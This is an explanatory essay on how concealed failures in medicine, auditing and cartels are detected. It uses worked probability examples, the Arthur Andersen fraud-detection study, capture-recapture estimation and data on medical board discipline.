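# Detecting concealed failures under self-regulation and external audit

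## Concealed failures and the people who might find them

A concealed failure is a breach, harm or defect that someone who knows of it keeps from those entitled to know. Surgeons, accountants, factory operators and software companies can all conceal failures. Whoever knows of the failure usually has a reason to stay quiet, so such failures tend to surface only when somebody else complains, reports, inspects or finds them by chance. Professional boards, audits, incident-reporting schemes and legal protection for whistleblowers all exist partly to expose more of these failures, and to expose them sooner. They differ in detection probability, the chance that somebody finds a given failure within a stated period, and in detection delay, the time from the start of a failure to its discovery. The time from discovery to disclosure counts separately.

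In a hypothetical clinic, five surgeons perform the same routine operation. Four of them see complications, such as an infection or a second operation, in about 4% of cases. The fifth operates on 200 patients a year and sees complications in 12% of cases, which is 24 a year where a colleague would have had about 8. Another surgeon at the clinic would probably have spared about 16 patients a year from harm, but no single patient's notes show whether that patient is one of the 16.

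### Concealed, unnoticed and undisclosed

Whether the clinic has a concealed failure depends on who knows about the surgeon's results. If nobody has ever compared the five surgeons, the failure is unnoticed, meaning that the responsible organisation has not itself discovered it. If the surgeon keeps a private tally and says nothing, the failure is both unnoticed and concealed, because he is hiding it and the clinic has still not discovered it.

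Now suppose the managers compared the figures last Monday and ordered a review, but have told neither the patients nor the board that licenses the surgeon. The failure is known inside the clinic but not yet disclosed. This isn't necessarily concealment, because the managers need some time to find out whether the surgeon simply takes the sickest patients. It becomes concealment once they intend to keep the patients and the board from finding out. Outsiders may be unable to tell the difference for months.

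English law has had to draw this line because the Limitation Act 1980 gives people a fixed time in which to sue, and that time starts later if the defendant deliberately concealed a relevant fact. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Canada Square v Potter*, the test the Supreme Court set out in 2023 requires that the defendant hid or withheld a fact relevant to the claim and meant to conceal it. Mishcon de Reya's *"Deliberate concealment" unveiled* (2023) adds that recklessness does not amount to intention, and that withholding counts even if the defendant had no obligation to disclose. In this last respect the legal notion is wider than the definition above, which requires that someone be entitled to know.

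The clinic's silence is enough to count as concealment, even if nobody destroys a file. But managers who have doubts about the surgeon and deliberately avoid calculating his complication rate have probably not concealed it, since they do not know it. As the UK Supreme Court notes in its press summary, the Act also treats a deliberate breach of duty as concealment if the breach is "unlikely to be discovered for some time". That covers a person who knowingly breaks a duty and counts on nobody looking. It does not obviously cover a person who avoids learning whether there is a breach, so an organisation that fears what it would find has a motive not to look.

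### What each person in the clinic knows

The surgeon knows his own cases better than anyone, but he may not know that his complication rate is unusual. *Complication Is Inevitable, but Suffering is Optional* explains that complications have many contributing factors, and a surgeon who wants an innocent reason for each of his 24 will usually find one. If he speaks up, he could lose referrals or his licence, and he could be sued. He also risks the contempt of his peers, since the same article describes surgical culture as particularly harsh in its criticism when complications occur. In return, he might get retraining, or treatment if illness or exhaustion is causing his poor results. He would also stop harming patients, which matters a good deal to most surgeons.

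His colleagues see how he works but few of his outcomes. A theatre nurse who assists at 25 of his operations in a year should expect three complications, whereas she would expect one with an average surgeon. But an average surgeon would have three or more in 25 operations about one time in thirteen by chance, so she has good grounds to hesitate. The surgeons in *Action ethical dilemmas in surgery* described the same difficulty in deciding fairly and objectively whether a colleague performs adequately. *The Moment of Patient Safety* links doctors' reluctance to criticise each other to the uncertainty of clinical practice, in which failure could happen to anyone. This reluctance is in some tension with the harshness that surgeons show each other, but perhaps not much, because people can be brutal in the coffee room and say nothing outside it.

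A junior colleague who speaks up may lose a career. In a letter to the journal *The Hospital*, printed as *The Responsibility of Silence* (1909), a former house surgeon (a junior hospital doctor) described watching a painfully slow surgeon operate on a frail old man. He admitted that he had kept quiet when he should have spoken, and pleaded that speaking would almost certainly have harmed his prospects. A colleague who does speak gains mostly a clear conscience, and only if the report leads to action.

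A patient knows only about her own operation. If her wound becomes infected, she cannot tell whether she is one of the 16 or one of the 8, and she hears about the cause only from people with a stake in it. Speaking up may bring her an apology, compensation and better care for the next patient, but it may also damage her relationship with a clinic she still needs for follow-up treatment. She may not know where to complain either. According to *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?*, most Americans are unaware that medical boards exist.

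The managers hold the theatre log, the readmission records and the complaints, and could compare all five surgeons in an afternoon. Over 200 operations the nurse's doubt disappears, because an average surgeon would have 24 or more complications in fewer than one year in 100,000. The managers would still have to check how ill the patients were to begin with. If they exposed a problem, they could lose revenue and perhaps face a series of lawsuits from former patients. The benefits of fewer injuries and fewer claims would come later and may go to their successors.

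The professional board can take away the surgeon's licence. Kaynak and Rahman (2024), in *It Takes More Than a Pill to Kill*, describe the American board as a state body, composed mostly of members of the profession, that licenses and disciplines practitioners. The board knows what others have chosen to tell it about this surgeon. *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators* calls such oversight "fundamentally reactive", because boards rely on reports, mainly from patients, peers and employers. If the board's members act, they protect the public and the profession's reputation, but they also take on a contested case against someone whose training and working life resemble their own.

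An outside auditor starts out knowing nothing about the surgeon. She learns what is in the records if the auditee (the organisation under audit) lets her see them. A serious finding helps her reputation, but she may lose the next contract because of it if the clinic chooses and pays its own auditor.

### Information that people volunteer and information that someone seeks

Everyone in the clinic knows part of what happened, but the managers, who could most easily combine that knowledge, have a financial stake in what it shows. We can classify the arrangements societies use to uncover failures despite this conflict of interest by who holds the information and who must act before anyone investigates.

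| Arrangement | Who holds the information | Who must act before anyone looks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation: members of a profession or industry make its rules, monitor each other and impose discipline | Fellow members | A member who reports, or the members' own body if it inspects |
| Complaint-driven oversight: the overseer opens an inquiry only after someone complains or reports | Patients, colleagues, employers | The person who complains |
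| External audit: a body outside the organisation examines its claims against stated criteria | The auditee | The auditor, or whoever orders the audit |
| Incident reporting: those involved in a harmful or near-harmful event file an account of it under a voluntary or compulsory scheme | The people who were there | One of them, by filing |
| Whistleblowing: a current or former member discloses an organisation's wrongdoing to someone who may be able to stop it | An insider | That insider |

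Complaint-driven oversight, incident reporting and whistleblowing start only when someone volunteers what they know. An auditor looks for that information and can start without waiting for anyone in the clinic to find the courage to speak up.

In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz made famous the distinction between "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight of government agencies by the US Congress. Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process* summarises their argument. In police patrol oversight, Congress itself reads documents, commissions studies, makes field observations and holds hearings, which takes substantial resources. In fire alarm oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, then responds when they raise the alarm. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators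 prefer fire alarms and that this preference isn't neglect of duty, because the burden of watching falls on the people who care most and Congress attends to what bothers its constituents.

The argument for fire alarms is a good one where the people close to a failure can recognise it. An interest group knows when it has lost a permit. The clinic's patients know that they are ill but not that their surgeon is the cause, and his nurse suspects a problem but can't rule out chance. A fire alarm needs someone who recognises the failure and would rather report it than stay silent, and concealment makes both less likely.

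Self-regulation is defined by who regulates, and the regulators may either wait for complaints or search for failures themselves. Many professional boards wait. *Regulatory tasks of national medical associations* describes the usual American sequence, in which a state board must investigate once someone has submitted a complaint. But *A case for revisiting peer review* lists Canadian provinces, the United Kingdom and Australia as places where the profession or the government screens all doctors, a random sample of them, or groups at higher risk, such as older doctors. Criticism of a board for waiting for complaints is therefore a criticism of complaint-driven oversight, and it would apply equally to a government inspectorate that waited.

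Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* distinguishes the common case of "internal reporting", in which an employee tells someone inside the organisation in the hope of a remedy, from "external whistle blowing", in which the employee goes to the press or a government agency. Internal reporting often leads to external whistle blowing when an organisation punishes or ignores employees who report internally. An incident report is narrower than either, since it describes an event and need not accuse anyone.

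*Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (Hickson, Boothman and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented hospital case to show how much an accurate incident report can leave hidden. A scan reveals a sponge inside a patient, and staff report it through the hospital's safety system. The first review finds a busy team and a wrong sponge count. The surgeon then tells the patient that incompetent nurses are to blame. The hospital's leaders question the team again only after the patient repeats this to them, and they learn that the surgeon had interrupted the count and refused to let a nurse repeat it. One member of the team had reported him before and seen nothing happen. His department chair defends him as "a skilled, productive surgeon", and a search of old cases turns up his name in three. Most of this information was already in the hospital's files or known to its staff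 when the sponge was reported.

### First-party, second-party and third-party checks

Some people who look for information are closer to the organisation than others. The American National Standards Institute's *1st, 2nd & 3rd Party Audits Explained* quotes the international guideline ISO 19011, which defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. In a first-party audit, the organisation checks itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or business partner checks it, and in a third-party audit, an independent certification body, accreditation body or regulator does.

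The clinic's quality manager makes a first-party check when she reviews the five surgeons. The check is still first-party if she hires a consultant to do it, because the international definition in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* counts a review by an external party on the organisation's behalf as internal. An insurer that pays for the operations and examines the clinic's results makes a second-party check. The insurer is outside the clinic but has its own interests, and might care more about expensive complications than about painful ones. An accreditation body that assesses the clinic against a published standard makes a third-party check. ANSI describes third-party auditors as having no direct relationship with customer or supplier, although a clinic that pays the accreditor's fee has a relationship of a kind with it.

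Auditors may also have reasons to keep quiet about failures. One remedy is a back-check, a second, independent measurement that tests whether the auditor reported truthfully. For example, another reviewer might check 20 of the patient files that the accreditor passed.

### The case for self-regulation and the case for outside checking

In *Self-Regulation*, Ogus (1997) sets out the economic case for letting a profession police itself. Its members know more about the work than any ministry, so they can write and interpret standards at lower cost. They can also monitor more cheaply, partly because regulator and regulated are more likely to trust each other. Informal rules are quicker to amend, and the trade normally bears the expense, whereas taxpayers typically pay for a public agency. In the clinic, another surgeon can watch the fifth man operate and see within an hour that he handles tissue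 badly, which would not show up in a spreadsheet. The fifth man might even admit to a respected peer, though probably not to an inspector, that his hands have begun to shake.

Professionals also have a collective reason to be strict. Patients cannot judge quality before they buy, so one bad surgeon damages the reputation of all surgeons. Ogus reports the argument that a self-regulatory body will therefore want to enforce its standards. Kaynak and Rahman add, from the sociology of professions, that outsiders cannot fully understand expert work and so cannot govern it without the experts' cooperation.

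Concern for its reputation may not lead a profession to enforce its standards. It can protect its name by removing a bad surgeon or by concealing his failures, and concealment is easier whenever outsiders cannot see the harm for themselves. Ogus quotes the economist John Kay's remark that "with self-regulation, regulatory capture is there from the outset". Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it regulates, and under self-regulation the industry is its own regulator.

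The argument for outside checking is simpler. A person with no stake in the result has no reason to distort it, so others can rely on her finding without asking what she stood to lose. If she can also choose when and where to look, she does not depend on a frightened nurse or a puzzled patient to come forward. She can review the records of all 1,000 operations the clinic performs in a year and see a pattern that nobody in theatre could have seen. Compared with a reviewer from the profession, though, she costs more, may misread what she finds, and sees only what the auditee's records contain and its managers hand over.

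These two cases conflict mainly over access, since the people best placed to see a failure usually have a stake in it. Some arrangements try to separate access from that stake by bringing in an outsider. An embedded assessor, for example, is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to internal systems, records or staff. The assessor can test the company's safety claims (checkable statements about a model's abilities or behaviour, its safeguards or the company's own practices) against more than the company chooses to publish.

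## How many failures stay hidden, and for how long

The number of failures that a complaints line or an audit exposes is a poor measure of how well it works. That number equals the true number of failures multiplied by the probability of detection, and usually nobody knows either factor. Suppose a complaints line exposes 30 botched operations a year at one hospital, and auditors expose 10 at another. If each hospital botches 100 operations a year, the complaints line exposes 30% of them and the auditors expose 10%. But if the first hospital botches 300 and the second only 12, the complaints line exposes 10% and the auditors 83%.

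A change in the number of detected cases is just as hard to interpret. Cartels are groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. When an authority catches more of them than it did last year, it may have become better at catching them, or its penalties may have stopped deterring companies from forming them, as Ormosi (2011) explains in *A tip of the iceberg?*. Wang (2013) shows in *Corporate Securities Fraud* that researchers who overlook undetected cases can misjudge whether an anti-fraud policy works.

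In most studies, discovered cartels last five to seven years on average. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, show that such durations imply a chance of about 15% that a cartel ends in a given year for any reason, including a quarrel among its members. Economists, including Harrington by his own admission, have mistaken this figure for the share of cartels that authorities catch each year.

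Suppose that 10% of cartels collapse each year and the authorities catch 6% of the rest. In a second case, 6% collapse and the authorities catch 10% of the rest. In both cases, a cartel has a 15.4% chance of ending each year and lasts about six and a half years on average. If the authorities never find a cartel that has already collapsed, they eventually catch 35% of cartels in the first case and 61% in the second. The durations of the cartels they catch follow the same distribution in both cases, so nobody can work out from those durations how many cartels escape.

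Data on discovered cartels don't reliably show how long undiscovered ones lasted. Some economists have argued that undiscovered cartels last longer because no authority cut them short, while others have argued that many fall apart before anyone notices them. Harrington and Wei find that the data can overstate or understate how long cartels typically last when some are more stable or more visible than others.

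### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

A better estimate requires a group of organisations that somebody has searched thoroughly enough to find nearly every failure. Hospital researchers can come close to this by rereading patient records. Among large companies, such a group emerged by accident after a 2001 accounting scandal destroyed the energy company Enron and then its auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large listed American companies used Andersen and had to find a new auditor. The new auditors had good reason to fear problems in the accounts they were taking over, while journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) looked for other frauds like Enron's.

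Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 companies that had other auditors. All the companies had more than $750 million in assets. The comparison covers only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients could not have deterred this misconduct, because it began before anyone expected that scrutiny.

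The method assumes that misconduct was equally common in both groups and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients. Let F be the share of companies with misconduct to find, and d the probability that ordinary scrutiny detects it. The share caught is then F among the former Andersen clients and F × d among the other companies, so dividing the second share by the first gives d. For example, about 4.9% of the other companies had to restate their accounts for something worse than a clerical error, against 14.4% of the former Andersen clients, so d is 4.9/14.4, or 0.34.

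Dyck and colleagues made this calculation for four types of misconduct. The case counts below follow from their published totals and ratios.

| Type of misconduct | Cases among 353 former Andersen clients | Cases among 2,404 other companies | Estimated detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged securities fraud that an auditor helped to expose | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements beyond clerical error | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
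| Alleged securities fraud of all kinds | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| Accounting enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Dyck says in the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* that the former Andersen clients had "three times as much detected fraud" as the others. That fits the first two rows, but the ratio is closer to two in the last two rows.

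For their best estimate, the economists pooled the auditor-exposed frauds with the restatements, because a new auditor was most likely to find everything in those two categories. This gives a detection probability of 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.45. Over a full business cycle beginning in 1998, an average of 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives their main estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

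This figure combines two different kinds of misconduct, because the 3.4% counts all securities fraud while the 0.33 comes from accounting problems. Using the economists' 0.47 estimate for securities fraud gives 7.2%. They chose 0.33 because new auditors could hardly have found every fraud outside the accounts, so 0.47 is probably too high. That is reasonable, but using 0.33 assumes that frauds outside the accounts are as hard to find as those inside them. An early draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) also gave different estimates, with detection at one quarter and the share of companies engaged in fraud at one in seven.

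### Were Andersen's clients typical?

Most of the evidence suggests that Andersen's clients had no more to hide than other companies. If they did have more to hide, the method would underestimate ordinary detection. *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) analysed restatements at about 1,000 large companies from 1997 to 2001 and found no significant difference between Andersen's clients and those of other large auditors, after controlling for size, region, time and industry. Dyck and colleagues found that Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of eight measures of known or suspected misconduct in 1998–2000. Restatements came closest to a significant difference, at 16.4% for Andersen's clients and 13.7% for the others. If that gap reflected a real difference in behaviour, the estimate from restatements would rise from 0.34 to about 0.40.

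The last months before Andersen's collapse are more of a worry. Cahan, Zhang and Veenman (2011), in *Did the waste management audit failures signal lower firm-wide audit quality at Arthur Andersen?*, found no overall difference in audit quality between Andersen and other auditors from 1992 to 2001. But among the clients most at risk of lawsuits, Andersen's clients used more aggressive accounting than other auditors' clients from August 2000 to December 2001. Most of that period falls after the years for which Dyck and colleagues tested whether the groups were alike, but misconduct that began then could still count in their results.

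The estimate for auditor-exposed fraud, which rests on the fewest cases in the table, also depends heavily on one industry. It doubled from 0.29 to 0.59 when the economists left out communications and transport companies. Judging from the published ratios, this industry supplied four of the seven cases among former Andersen clients. The estimate from restatements rose only slightly, to 0.36, and deserves more weight because it comes from eight times as many cases.

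The economists also examined the same companies in 2004–2006, when the extra attention had presumably faded. On all three available measures, they found no statistically significant difference between how often Andersen's former clients and other companies were caught. The former clients should still have been caught more often if they were simply more prone to misconduct, and less often if the earlier scrutiny had merely brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway. But the later period had only 53 securities fraud cases, too few to rule out a moderate difference either way.

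### Was the scrutiny complete?

Changing audit firms almost certainly did not give every former Andersen client an independent second review. *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change* (2007) distinguishes clients that left their Andersen team from those that followed it to a new firm. Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate that a quarter of clients changed audit firm but kept the same partner. A partner who had missed or tolerated a problem at Andersen had little reason to expose it a year later, although the new firm's reviewers might.

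If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the misconduct among Andersen's former clients, the probability of ordinary detection would fall from 0.33 to 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26. Scrutiny of all companies also rose after Enron, so the comparison group was probably watched more closely than usual. Both problems make the true detection probability lower than the estimate. The economists therefore call their estimate an upper bound, but this holds only if Andersen's clients were typical.

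There is some independent evidence that the new auditors were stricter, at least with large clients. Krishnan, Raghunandan and Yang (2007), in *Were former Andersen clients treated more leniently than other clients?*, found that auditors expressed formal doubt about the survival of 5.6% of large former Andersen clients and 2.3% of other large companies. Among small companies the pattern reversed, with 6.2% for former Andersen clients and 14.5% for others. The study covered only clients of the biggest audit firms, and Dyck and colleagues suspect that those firms had refused the riskiest small clients. When they looked at small companies with any auditor, the former Andersen clients again had more detected misconduct.

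This evidence makes one-third a sensible working estimate of the share of serious accounting misconduct that was detected at large American companies around 2001, though a quarter or a half would not be very surprising. Other methods give lower estimates. Dyck and colleagues report a statistical model by Zakolyukina in which 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and the probability of detection is only 6%. Such a model includes many manipulations too small to lead to a lawsuit, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

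### Does "fraud" include mere allegation?

The study counts lawsuits that companies settled out of court as securities frauds, so no judge or jury decided whether anyone intended to deceive. To screen out weak claims, it excludes suits that courts dismissed and those that settled for less than $3 million. A company with nothing to hide might still pay more than that to avoid a trial, so the 10% may include some innocent companies.

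Companies can also conceal failures without falsifying their accounts. Shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for failing to disclose that much of its revenue depended on price fixing, even though its accounts broke no accounting rules.

Restatements are weaker evidence of fraud because some of them correct honest mistakes. The same method, applied to restatements, gives an estimate that 41% of large companies misreport their finances in an average year. The economists warn against reading this as severe misreporting, and the estimate covers unnoticed failures as well as concealed ones.

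### What silence proves

Suppose that 10% of companies are committing fraud and that a check has a one-third chance of detecting a fraud. Out of 1,000 companies, 100 are committing fraud. The check exposes about 33 of them and passes the other 67, along with the 900 honest companies. A company that passes therefore still has a 67 in 967 chance, or about 6.9%, of hiding a fraud.

For any detection probability d, the chance of a hidden failure after a clean result is:

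0.1(1 − d) / (0.1(1 − d) + 0.9)

This falls to 1.1% when d is 0.9 but stays at 10% when d is zero, because a clean result from a check that cannot detect the fraud provides no evidence. The formula assumes that the check never flags an honest company.

How reassuring silence should be depends on d, but people often don't ask what d was. In the hypothetical clinic, a year without complaints about the fifth surgeon is weak evidence that he is safe, because his patients could not see his complication rate. A year in which the managers compared all five surgeons and found nothing unusual would be much better evidence. An audit falls somewhere in between, depending partly on how many files the auditor reads.

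Several weak checks can in principle be as effective as one strong check. If each check has an independent one-third chance of finding the fraud, the chance that all six checks miss it is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. After six clean results, the chance of a hidden fraud is about 1.0%, slightly lower than after one clean result from a check that finds 90% of frauds.

### How long a failure lasts before an audit finds it

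Suppose an auditor visits every T months, and each visit has the same probability d of finding a failure that is still going on. If the failure is equally likely to begin at any point between visits, the first visit comes T/2 months later on average. The auditor needs 1/d visits on average to find it. The first of these is already accounted for, so the remaining 1/d − 1 visits add T months each. The mean detection delay is therefore:

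T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

For yearly audits with d at one-third, the average delay before detection is 12 × (3 − 1/2), or 30 months. Auditing every six months would halve the delay to 15 months if each visit were as thorough, but the extra visits could easily fail to shorten it if each examined half as much. Keeping yearly visits and doubling the detection probability to two-thirds would reduce the delay to 12 months.

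Delays vary widely around the average. With yearly audits and d at one-third, an auditor finds a third of failures at the first visit, but about 13% remain undetected after five visits. An auditee who knows the schedule can start the misconduct just after the auditor leaves, which puts the next visit 12 months away and raises the mean delay to 36 months.

The one-third detection rate in the Andersen study covers 25 months, which is equivalent to about 18% a year if the chance of discovery was the same in every month. If each year of ordinary scrutiny counts as one check, the mean delay before discovery would be just over five years. This estimate is rough because it assumes that frauds continue until someone finds them, but some will stop earlier and never come to light.

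### Why skilled concealment breaks the formulas

Both the six clean results and the 30-month delay depend on the assumption that audits are independent, so that a failure that has survived five audits has the same chance of being found at the sixth as a new one. This would be true if detection were a matter of luck, such as which files the auditor opened. But an auditor who accepted a forged invoice last March will probably accept a similar one this March, and the forger now knows what the auditor looks for. Well-hidden failures therefore make up a growing share of those that survive.

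Suppose half of all failures are badly hidden, with a 60% chance of discovery at each yearly audit, and half are well hidden, with a 1 in 15 chance. The average chance of detecting a new failure at its first audit is still one-third. But the mean delay before discovery is 14 months for badly hidden failures and 174 months for well hidden ones. The overall mean is therefore 94 months, compared with 30 months if every failure had an independent one-third chance of discovery at each audit. After six clean audits, the chance of a hidden failure would be 3.6%, compared with 1.0% under independence.

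These numbers are invented, but delays of many years do happen. Dyck and colleagues mention the Japanese company Olympus, which hid a $730 million loss for 20 years through bad acquisitions and accounting tricks. Twenty more audits of the same kind might have done little to expose the loss, but a new auditor who searched differently, or an employee who talked, could have made detection more likely.

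### Estimating the hidden cases from two lists

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many failures remain hidden without finding them all. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake. Researchers apply the same method to people and crimes by comparing two lists.

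Suppose patients' complaints identify 40 botched operations at a hospital, a separate search identifies 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The search found half of the 40 operations that patients complained about. If it also found half of all botched operations, there were 100 in total, and 30 remain hidden because the two lists together contain only 70 different operations. The standard formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the number of operations on both: 40 × 50 / 20 = 100.

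*Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) sets out what this requires. The population must not change between the two counts, the researcher must match the cases correctly, and the cases must have similar chances of being on a list. Appearing on one list must not affect a case's chance of appearing on the other. This last condition is independence, which the researcher cannot check from the two lists alone.

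Suppose the hospital had another 100 botched operations in which the surgeon altered the notes and the patient never suspected anything. Neither list could have included them. The counts would still be 40, 50 and 20, and the formula would still give 100, although the true total was 200. Hidden cases are usually hard to find rather than impossible, but the estimate is still too low. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) explains that lists become dependent whenever some cases are easier to catch than others, even if the people compiling them never communicate. Both lists then contain many of the same easy cases, so the overlap is too large and the estimate of the total too small. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) says this kind of overlap is common in disease surveillance.

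The formula can also overestimate the total. If nurses don't file a report once a patient has complained, complaints and reports will overlap too little.

Researchers can reduce these problems by estimating each type of case separately, or by adding a third list to model some of the dependence. Neither is certain to work. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that if the lists are "irreparably dependent", researchers cannot identify the size of the population.

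Ormosi used a more elaborate version of the method on cartels that the European Commission caught between 1985 and 2005, treating companies caught more than once as recaptured animals. He estimated that the authorities discover less than one-fifth of all cartels. His calculation allows for companies entering and leaving the market, but it leaves out companies that were never caught. Those companies are probably better at hiding, so the true share of cartels discovered is likely to be lower. Being caught may also change a company's chance of being caught again, because it learns to hide better or because the authorities watch it more closely.

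## Why oversight that waits for complaints is slow

A licensing board that waits for complaints does nothing about a harmful doctor until he has hurt someone and that person has realised who was at fault, found out where to complain and decided to do it. The board must then judge the complaint worth investigating, gather evidence, hold a hearing, choose a sanction and publish it. Cases drop out at every step, and a doctor whose case continues usually keeps practising in the meantime.

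### From harm to complaint

Researchers can count the patients who never complain only by looking for them. In *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, Law and Hansen (2009) cite a Harvard study of 51 New York hospitals that linked about 1% of discharges in 1984 to medical negligence. Fewer than 2% of those patients filed a malpractice claim. More may have complained to a board, since that costs less than a lawsuit, but probably not many. In *Physician Misconduct and Public Disclosure Practices at the Medical Board of California*, a 2008 report for the state legislature, Sala applied national injury rates to California and estimated that serious injuries from negligent or incompetent hospital care outnumbered the board's quality-of-care complaints by about ten to one.

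Many of these patients presumably never learned that anyone had been negligent. Others have no grievance. In *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, Allensworth and Gallagher (2024) describe a Tennessee doctor, Michael Lapaglia, who sold prescriptions for $300 in cash. His customers had no reason to complain because they got what they paid for, and the people harmed by the resulting trade in pills had never met him.

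A patient who does recognise misconduct may not know who to tell. In October 2018 the polling company Harris surveyed 2,018 American adults online for the Federation of State Medical Boards. *National Survey Shows Most Americans Are Uninformed About State Medical Boards* (AbuDagga, 2020), written for the campaign group Public Citizen, reports that only 49% knew that state boards license and regulate doctors, and 31% knew that a complaint about a doctor should go to the board first. Most of the others would have gone first to a lawyer, an insurer, the doctor's employer or the American Medical Association, none of which can take away a licence.

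In the same survey, 409 people (20%) said they had experienced misconduct by a doctor, which the pollsters defined as unethical, unprofessional or substandard behaviour. Of these, 33% had complained about the doctor to an organisation. Women were more likely than men to say they had experienced misconduct but less likely to have reported it (30% against 41%).

The 33% includes complaints to hospitals and insurers as well as boards, so the share that reached a board can be no higher and is probably much lower. The figure also leaves out everyone who suffered misconduct without realising it. On the other hand, nobody checked the respondents' accounts, and some of the two-thirds who did not complain may have experienced only rudeness from a doctor and reasonably decided not to pursue it.

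### From complaint to sanction

California's medical board received 7,000 to 12,000 complaints a year from 2000 to 2007. Staff in its complaints office closed more than 80% of them without action, including over 90% of those from the public. They sent 14–23% to a field investigator, and investigators passed 13–23% of their cases to the state's Attorney General for formal charges. The board filed charges against doctors in 220 to 324 cases a year, or very roughly 3% of complaints. In about half of those cases, the doctor lost his licence.

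Some of the complaints that staff closed were groundless or outside the board's powers. But Sala found that each year staff also closed between 1,400 and 4,100 complaints that they thought had merit, mostly because there was too little evidence to justify an investigation.

Allensworth and Gallagher put the share of complaints against American doctors that lead to public discipline at about 2%. *Sex, Drugs, and Continuing Education* (2026) found that yearly sanctions by Michigan's Board of Medicine averaged 11.3% of yearly complaints between 2011 and 2023. The Michigan figure doesn't track individual complaints to their outcome, and it includes fines for minor breaches. Across all 27 of the state's health professions, more than 18% of disciplinary orders concerned only missed continuing education. Complaints in those professions rose by 83% over the period while sanctions fell by 4%, either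 because the regulator had too few staff to handle more cases or, possibly, because a growing share of complaints were weak.

Because people also complain about bills and bad manners, a low rate of discipline doesn't prove that medical boards let dangerous doctors go. Doctors with malpractice payments or hospital discipline on their records are a better test. According to research that Allensworth and Gallagher cite, an American doctor who has paid out on ten malpractice claims has only a one in three chance of being disciplined by a board. More than half of doctors whose hospitals discipline them never receive a board sanction. Malpractice payments are a crude measure of competence, but ten of them should prompt a board to look closely at the doctor.

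The best figures on how long complaints take to resolve come from Australia, where one national agency handles complaints about most health professions. *Outcomes of notifications to health practitioner boards* (Spittal, Studdert and colleagues, 2016) followed all 8,307 notifications the agency received in 2011 and 2012 about practitioners in ten professions. The boards closed 36% within three months, 74% within a year and 91% within two years. They took no further action in 68% of closed cases and restricted the practitioner's work in 10%. Only 21 notifications, about 0.3%, ended in suspension or loss of registration.

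Serious cases took longest, but it's hard to say how long. The study gives a median of 70 months for the 21 removals, which cannot be right as printed because the researchers followed no case for more than 54 months. They also had no data from New South Wales, which runs its own system, and 5% of cases were still open when data collection ended. Open cases tend to be serious, so the true number of removals was probably somewhat higher than 21.

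The study also found that the likelihood of a restriction depended heavily on who complained. A notification from an employer had 6.9 times the odds of leading to a restriction compared with one from a patient or relative, and a notification from a fellow practitioner had 2.9 times the odds. Colleagues may recognise danger better than patients do, or may speak up only about the worst cases. Spittal and colleagues also raise the possibility that boards discount what patients tell them.

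Delay at this stage is particularly harmful because the board already knows the doctor's name. Allensworth and Gallagher found that the Tennessee board took three years to act against one over-prescriber, while he practised on a clean licence. His prescribing probably led to five fatal overdoses in a single year. In 2013 the board learned about an obstetrician who had apparently traded drugs for sex with 11 patients. It revoked his licence in 2017 and gave it back in 2018.

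### What the hearing misses

Lapaglia's hearing in July 2019 shows how a case can weaken even after it reaches the board. He had lost the right to prescribe controlled drugs after a state drugs case in 2014, and had got round this by forging a partner's signature. By the time of the hearing, he had pleaded guilty to two federal felonies. The doctor who led the panel's deliberations was on his second day in the job. The panel gave Lapaglia back his licence without hearing that North Carolina's board had disciplined him over a relationship with a 16-year-old patient, although that record was public and easy to find.

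To see whether such leniency was typical, Allensworth and Gallagher coded the Tennessee board's public disciplinary decisions in 264 cases from 2016 to 2020. They compared them with 218 decisions from 2019 and 2020 by the tribunal that judges British doctors, where most panels have a non-doctor majority. They called a sanction severe if it stopped the doctor practising, even temporarily. Tennessee imposed a severe sanction in 56% of cases and the British tribunal in 88%. In sexual misconduct cases, the figures were 67% and 95%.

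The British tribunal was likely to look harsher because it hears only the serious cases. Officials at the General Medical Council, the British regulator, settle milder ones with a warning or an agreed restriction before they reach the tribunal. Comparing similar offences helps, but a category as broad as sexual misconduct can still contain worse cases in one country than in the other. In one respect, however, the coding makes Tennessee look harsher, because it counts a doctor who quietly surrenders his licence as severely punished.

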